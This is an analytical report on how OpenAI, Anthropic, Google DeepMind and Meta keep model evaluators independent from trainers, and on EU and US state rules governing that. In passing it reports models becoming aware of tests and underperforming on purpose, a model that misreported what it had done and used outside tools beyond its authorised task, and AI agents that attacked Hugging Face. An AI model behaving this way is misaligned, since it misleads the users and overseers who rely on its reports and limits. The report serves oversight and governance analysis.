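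Even if evaluators share only a score, the training team can use it to choose which version to release. Suppose the team submits ten versions of a model for testing, each with a true ability of 52%. On a 200-task test, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 47%, and the team could launch that version as the safest. The effect would be smaller in practice because all ten versions face the same tasks. Evaluators can guard against it by limiting how many versions they score, or by saving one set of tasks for the version the company intends to release.

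Every test eventually stops being useful, because people leak it, the training team learns too much about it or models become too good at it. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of its main hacking benchmark, but none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. It had also retired its other hacking tests because they added little information. Reporting one model's results on both versions is good practice, because a reader who saw scores fall from 92% to zero might otherwise think the newer model was worse at hacking.

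A company can give a retired test to the training team for tracking progress, but should be careful about putting it in the training data. A model that has read many old tests may learn to recognise new ones and behave differently in them. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's latest frontier model is much more aware of being tested than earlier ones, though he finds it unclear how much this affects the results. The weapons part of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance.

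### Google's two kinds of evaluation

Google's first technical report on Gemini, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (reposted by HackerNoon), clearly distinguishes tests for trainers from tests for decision-makers. The Gemini team used development evaluations for "hill-climbing", which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping the changes that improve its score. The team designed these tests itself or took them from outside benchmarks.

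Assurance evaluations were for governance and review. A group outside the model development team conducted them using strictly held-out data, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. Only high-level insights went back into training. Google gives almost the same description in its undated guidance for developers. In both accounts, assurance evaluations include tests for dangerous capabilities.

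The May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro made this distinction. Google DeepMind wrote that it held out the prompts to prevent overfitting, where a model fits one test so closely that its score is a poor measure of anything else. An internal council used the results when deciding on the release. But the results in that section covered content policies, such as those on child safety. Google DeepMind reported its weapons and hacking tests separately, so the statement about holding out prompts did not clearly apply to them.

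Later cards keep only part of the arrangement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) no longer lists assurance evaluations or includes the promise to hold out prompts. It still describes specialist red teams outside the model development team, which send back only high-level findings. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) repeat this description. The July card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, places these red teams in Google's Trust & Safety organisation. For Gemini 4 Argon, Mowshowitz lists ordinary evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, but does not mention assurance evaluations.

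Google may still run assurance evaluations under another name, or may have left them out to keep the cards short. But red teamers look for new weaknesses and can change their approach as they go, while a held-out test stays fixed so that a company can compare one model with the next. If trainers had seen the test, that comparison would be unreliable however independent the red team was.

### Models that help test themselves

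Evaluators can keep a test from every person on the training team and still lose some independence if both teams rely on the same AI model. Testing now produces more material than people can read, so companies use models to mark answers, search transcripts and write test software. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for its R&D Automation Index of September 2026, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The index measures automation rather than danger, but it has the same weakness as a danger test in which Claude models mark Claude's answers.

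Anthropic has also used its own models in safety testing. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's danger tests. Google DeepMind used Gemini to judge Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on an image-understanding benchmark. Outside investigators also face pressure to use AI. When METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face, they had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments.

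A second team normally helps by catching what the first team missed. Suppose a training team uses a model to search for dangerous behaviour, and the model misses 100 of 1,000 real cases. A separate team whose different method also missed one case in ten, at random, would catch about 90 of those 100. But if the separate team used the same model with similar instructions, it would probably miss nearly all of them. The two teams would then report similar results, and executives might take this as confirmation. If the separate team used a closely related model that shared half of the first model's blind spots, it would still miss at least 50 of them.

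The problem is worse if the training team has already used the grader to train the new model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give the kind that scores well. If another AI model gives those scores, the new model learns to produce answers that grader scores highly, including answers with mistakes it tends to miss. An evaluation team using the same grader would tend to miss those mistakes too. Google DeepMind lists reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among its safety measures for Gemini, and also uses an automated rater in its safety tests. If the same model were both critic and rater, the tests would lose much of their value even if every question were new.

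Human checks on an AI grader can also be one-sided. In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on an automated test of its content policies in several languages. People reviewed the answers the test had flagged and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. Reviewing flagged answers is useful, but it can only make a model look safer. To find violations the grader missed, someone also has to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

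Evaluators can measure a grader's mistakes by giving it examples whose correct marks they already know. Suppose they collect 100 transcripts of successful hacking and the grader recognises 90 of them. If it reports a success rate of 45% for a new model, the true rate is probably nearer 50%, assuming the grader never marks a failure as a success. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 calls for a similar check on shared tools. But evaluators can only collect the kinds of success they know about, and the new model may have found another kind.

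A grader from another company would probably have different blind spots, but the evaluators would have to send it secret questions and transcripts of dangerous behaviour. An older in-house model avoids that problem and gives the new model less opportunity to influence its own grading, but it may be too weak to understand what the new model did. Whichever grader they choose, the evaluators should control its version and instructions, so that the training team can't change the grading by updating the grader.

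Test software needs similar care, because evaluators probably use AI to write much of it. Suppose a model writes the program that checks whether each hacking attempt succeeded, and the program misses one way of taking control of a server. If the training team and the evaluators both use that program, or use separate versions written by the same model, both may record a successful attempt as a failure. A person on the evaluation team should therefore write or review the code that checks for success, and test it on attempts whose results people have confirmed by hand.

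## How AI developers arrange evaluation now, and what rules require

AI developers publish far more about their test results than about who manages the testers. OpenAI's arrangements are the easiest to trace, because the company has described its decision process in detail and reporters covered a dispute over its evaluation team in 2026. Part of its reporting line is still not public.

### How a test result reaches OpenAI's leadership

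OpenAI set out who decides what in an appendix to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 its Frontier Governance Framework still referred readers to that appendix for details. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the process may soon change.

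When OpenAI has a new model that may be much better at hacking than its predecessors, staff put the test results, and anything that affects how to read them, in a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders. If the model has reached the threshold, the group also reviews a second report, on safeguards, to judge whether they reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision.

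The same executive appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. At the current pace of releases, a member would judge roughly three models before leadership decided whether to reappoint them. OpenAI uses short terms to bring in fresh perspectives, which is a benefit. But a member who had opposed two of the three launches might reasonably doubt that they would be reappointed.

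OpenAI's framework does not name the group's members or require them to come from outside research and product. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so one appointee can settle a disagreement among members. The group advises leadership, which can decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch.

OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That is sensible where a small fix would do, but it means the reviewers account for disruption to the business before leadership considers it again.

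Another clause could give leadership an argument for launching. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI itself would judge whether most of them were met.

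Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An evaluator could therefore find out whether the group had accepted an alarming result. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it does not specifically promise to reveal when leadership has overruled the group.

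The board's Safety and Security Committee is above leadership. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are stronger than the advisory group's. However, the appendix describes no regular channel from the evaluators to the committee. If directors hear only from the executives who approved a launch, they may not know that a decision should be reversed.

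The latest official account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. A model now needs a safety review before it advances to each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI may review these determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" could matter, because under the 2025 framework the group received a report on every covered model. OpenAI may mean that routine cases don't need the whole group, but then someone else has to decide which cases are routine.

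### Who manages OpenAI's evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI listed a head of preparedness and a head of safety systems as separate posts. Three months later the Financial Times reported that the company had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and apparently nobody lost their job.

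OpenAI denied having disbanded the team. It told reporters that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin updated the article with the denial and admitted that The Next Web should have asked for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The two accounts of the new arrangement are compatible, and differ mainly over whether people who work in separate groups under one executive still count as a team.

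The evaluators' independence depends less on the name than on who manages Jain, which OpenAI's statement did not cover. If she reports to an executive who also runs research, that person could settle a dispute between evaluators and trainers before it reached the chief executive. Amelia Glaese's title is vice president of research and safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The title suggests that evaluators and trainers may answer to the same executive below the chief executive, but it doesn't establish who manages Jain or who sets the evaluators' pay.

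The three research leaders' other duties also matter, and OpenAI's description does not make clear whether those include improving the capabilities they test. A cybersecurity lead who only tests models has little reason to want a low score, but one who also helps make models better at cybersecurity would be judging the results of that work.

Splitting the work by subject lets a biologist, who can manage biological tests better than a generalist can, run them and talk every day to the trainers working on biology. But three small groups may find it harder than one large team to defend a shared budget for computing power or to notice that the same shortcut has weakened all their tests. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but then much depends on her standing with other executives.

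The reorganisation came during a period of high turnover. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's shorter testing schedule in 2025, had recently left, as had the company's ethics chief and its chief futurist. Several commercial executives left in the same period, so the departures alone are poor evidence of a campaign against safety staff. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives executives and shareholding employees an extra reason to want successful launches.

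### Whether findings change decisions at OpenAI

American bank regulators suggested looking for a record of findings that led to changes as a sign of influence. An organisation chart shows only who could influence a decision. In at least two cases in 2026, findings led to changes at OpenAI.

The first involved a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two thresholds. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at that level needs strong safeguards during development as well as at launch. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra projects paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing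 power needed to run the models it covered. Glaese told reporters that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model with stronger safeguards.

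This finding cost the company money and delayed its work, so it is good evidence that evaluators had some influence. It is harder to know how much influence they had, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier and the company was already tightening security. It also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security links these pauses to both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. Outsiders cannot tell how much work OpenAI would have stopped because of the evaluation alone.

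OpenAI's monitoring rules also include something close to a power to delay. When the automated system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so anyone who wants the work to continue has to produce evidence that it is safe. The rule covers training and testing, but OpenAI has described nothing similar for an evaluator who objects to a launch.

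The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI dropped the launch in late September after researchers flagged problems during internal tests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but it also behaved more deceptively. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks. Jain described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and reporting back to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

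OpenAI gave up a better-performing product shortly before its annual developer conference. The researchers' warning therefore had influence, which the JPMorgan reviewers largely lacked.

Independence, by contrast, concerns whether evaluators would report a bad result, and whether the company would listen, when the people who control the evaluators' careers wanted a good one. In this case, those people had several reasons of their own to cancel. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a bad product, and paying customers would have been among the first harmed. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had called for a slower pace of AI development earlier that month. An evaluation team that reported to the head of product might therefore have won the same argument.

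Some invented numbers show how little the decision reveals about independence. Suppose a developer with independent evaluators would have shelved such a model 95% of the time in those circumstances, and a developer with dependent evaluators 80% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the evaluators are independent at:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

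That is barely above the initial 50%. If the flaw had threatened only strangers, and dependent evaluators would have won 20% of the time, the same decision would have raised the chance to 83%. The most informative cases are those where customers wanted the model, the danger fell on other people and nobody outside the company was watching, so outsiders are unlikely to hear about them.

The reported problems also concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and different staff may test for each. A company could take evidence of deception seriously and still allow too little time to test the model's hacking ability.

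One cancelled launch also doesn't show how OpenAI handled its other launches. In emails described by the New York Times, by contrast, OpenAI executives put the release schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring. Since OpenAI already documents its advisory group's reasoning, it could publish how often the group recommended a delay or stronger safeguards and how often leadership agreed. If the group had objected to four of twelve launches and leadership had overruled it three times, the cancelled launch would be an exception to how leadership usually responded.

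OpenAI may soon require written arguments at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company eventually aims to produce a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It would make hidden assumptions easier to challenge. But if the training team wrote and approved the case, self-assessment bias would affect the argument built on the test scores instead of the scores themselves.

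### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic has given a central role to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a report of the evaluators' findings went to this officer and the chief executive, who together decided whether the model had reached a threshold and whether to release it. Before a release, they shared the report and any comments from staff and outside experts with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

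The first two people to hold the post, both co-founders, were also technical leaders. Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, was chief science officer. A euro-area bank could not let its head of model development supervise its validators. Anthropic could reply that a leading scientist understands the evidence and that the training team will listen to one. In the bank regulators' terms, such an officer has competence and influence but a weaker incentive to find fault with the company's own research.

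Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, a rewrite, in February 2026, so the 2024 procedure may no longer describe its practice. The internal stress-testing team that saw Anthropic's full 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the separate reviewers that a bank-style validation process would have. How much this team protects against pressure depends on whether the reviewers and evaluators answer to the same executive.

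Evaluation findings have changed Anthropic's decisions too. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for helping with biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, which made the launch more expensive.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. One of them is the AGI Safety Council, led in 2025 by Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. A council can include people with different interests, so a member who also holds a research post is less of a problem than a sole reviewer who does. A group outside the model development team ran Google's assurance evaluations, but Google did not specify in its description who managed that group.

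Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, involved the developers most directly. The relevant research or product teams reviewed the assessment of remaining risk, and reviewers from other fields joined as needed. A leadership team then either approved the release, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. Meta has since reorganised its AI work under a new division, Superintelligence Labs, so this arrangement may be out of date as well.

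The table compares the four companies. "Not stated" means that the documents and statements described above do not give an answer.

| Developer and date | Who runs the tests | Whom the testers report to | Who reviews the findings | Who decides on release | Does a reviewer also lead research or product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Apparently staff under separate leads for cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | Those leads, then Saachi Jain, the head of safety; her manager is not stated | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated |
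| Anthropic, October 2024 | Its own staff; the team is not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with comments from others | The same two people | Yes, the officer was chief science officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | For some tests, a group outside model development | Not stated | Internal councils | Not fully stated; a council used test results in the decision | Yes, the head of one council |
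| Meta, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Research or product teams, with others as needed | A leadership team | Yes |

These documents do not show that any of the four companies keeps its evaluators' managers separate from research and product all the way up to the chief executive. Some of the companies may well have such a reporting line and not have described it. Publishing it would carry little risk, since a list of job titles would not help anyone misuse a model.

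### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to requiring separation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe, large-scale risks, and its suggested allocation resembles the three lines model:

- A board committee, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
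- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk work and must not also be in charge of research or product.
- An internal auditor or equivalent checks the system and gives the board assurance about it.

A company that adopts this allocation, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it has met this part of the code, but it may choose a different one that suits its structure. The code also treats it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when the staff who assess risks have enough independence. It therefore encourages separation between executives but does not require a separate chain of managers for every evaluator.

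This would still be a meaningful change for some developers. If Anthropic had named its chief science officer as the executive who monitors risk, it could not have relied on the presumption, though it could have named someone else. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. It makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in Europe and gives that company's board oversight of the risks. It does not identify an executive who monitors risk without running research or product. OpenAI may have named one in a fuller document, since the code asks companies to publish only a summary. But outsiders cannot use the summary to check whether OpenAI follows this part of the code, which matters most for evaluators. The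 Preparedness Framework also leaves launch decisions to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, not the Irish board.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and what internal governance practices ensure that this happens. A developer could satisfy these provisions with evaluators who report to the head of training, as long as it described its practices truthfully and followed them. The law doesn't specifically require it to publish who its evaluators report to.

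SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These developers must update officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter. An evaluator whose manager withheld an alarming result could get it to the board without that manager's permission. But a quarter is almost as long as the gap between major releases, so the warning could arrive after the launch. The channel is also meant for serious dangers and legal violations, so an evaluator may hesitate to use it to dispute whether a 54% hacking score should have been 49%.

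New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks and report safety incidents to the state. Like California, New York lets them choose who tests their models and who manages the testers.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent annual audits from 2028. An auditor could compare a company's published process with its emails and meeting minutes, much as European supervisors do at banks, and might discover that product leadership had repeatedly shortened the tests. However, each audit would cover about three major releases, mostly after the company had made them. An audit requirement also doesn't make a company separate its testing staff from its training staff. If a developer's public framework allowed the training team to run the tests, an auditor who checked only whether the company followed its framework would have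 no grounds to object.

| Rule | Legal force | Must testers be separate from developers? | Main requirement for internal arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law | Partly: the suggested allocation separates the executive who monitors risk from research and product | Allocation of responsibilities, including oversight and assurance |
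| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Binding | No | Disclosure, and a protected channel for employees |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding | No | Disclosure and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Binding | The audit requirement does not itself separate them | Independent annual audits |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

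The White House accord covers the broadest range of safeguards but has the least legal force. A company that took it seriously could use its internal controls to protect evaluators' budgets and give the head of evaluation direct access to the board committee, but a less committed company could set up the same committee and let the chief executive decide what information it receives.

OpenAI says its November 2026 agreements with outside assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. The assessors have very different roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, setting its own priorities within agreed limits on access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Both could find serious faults in a model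 without examining who set the in-house evaluators' deadlines or pay.
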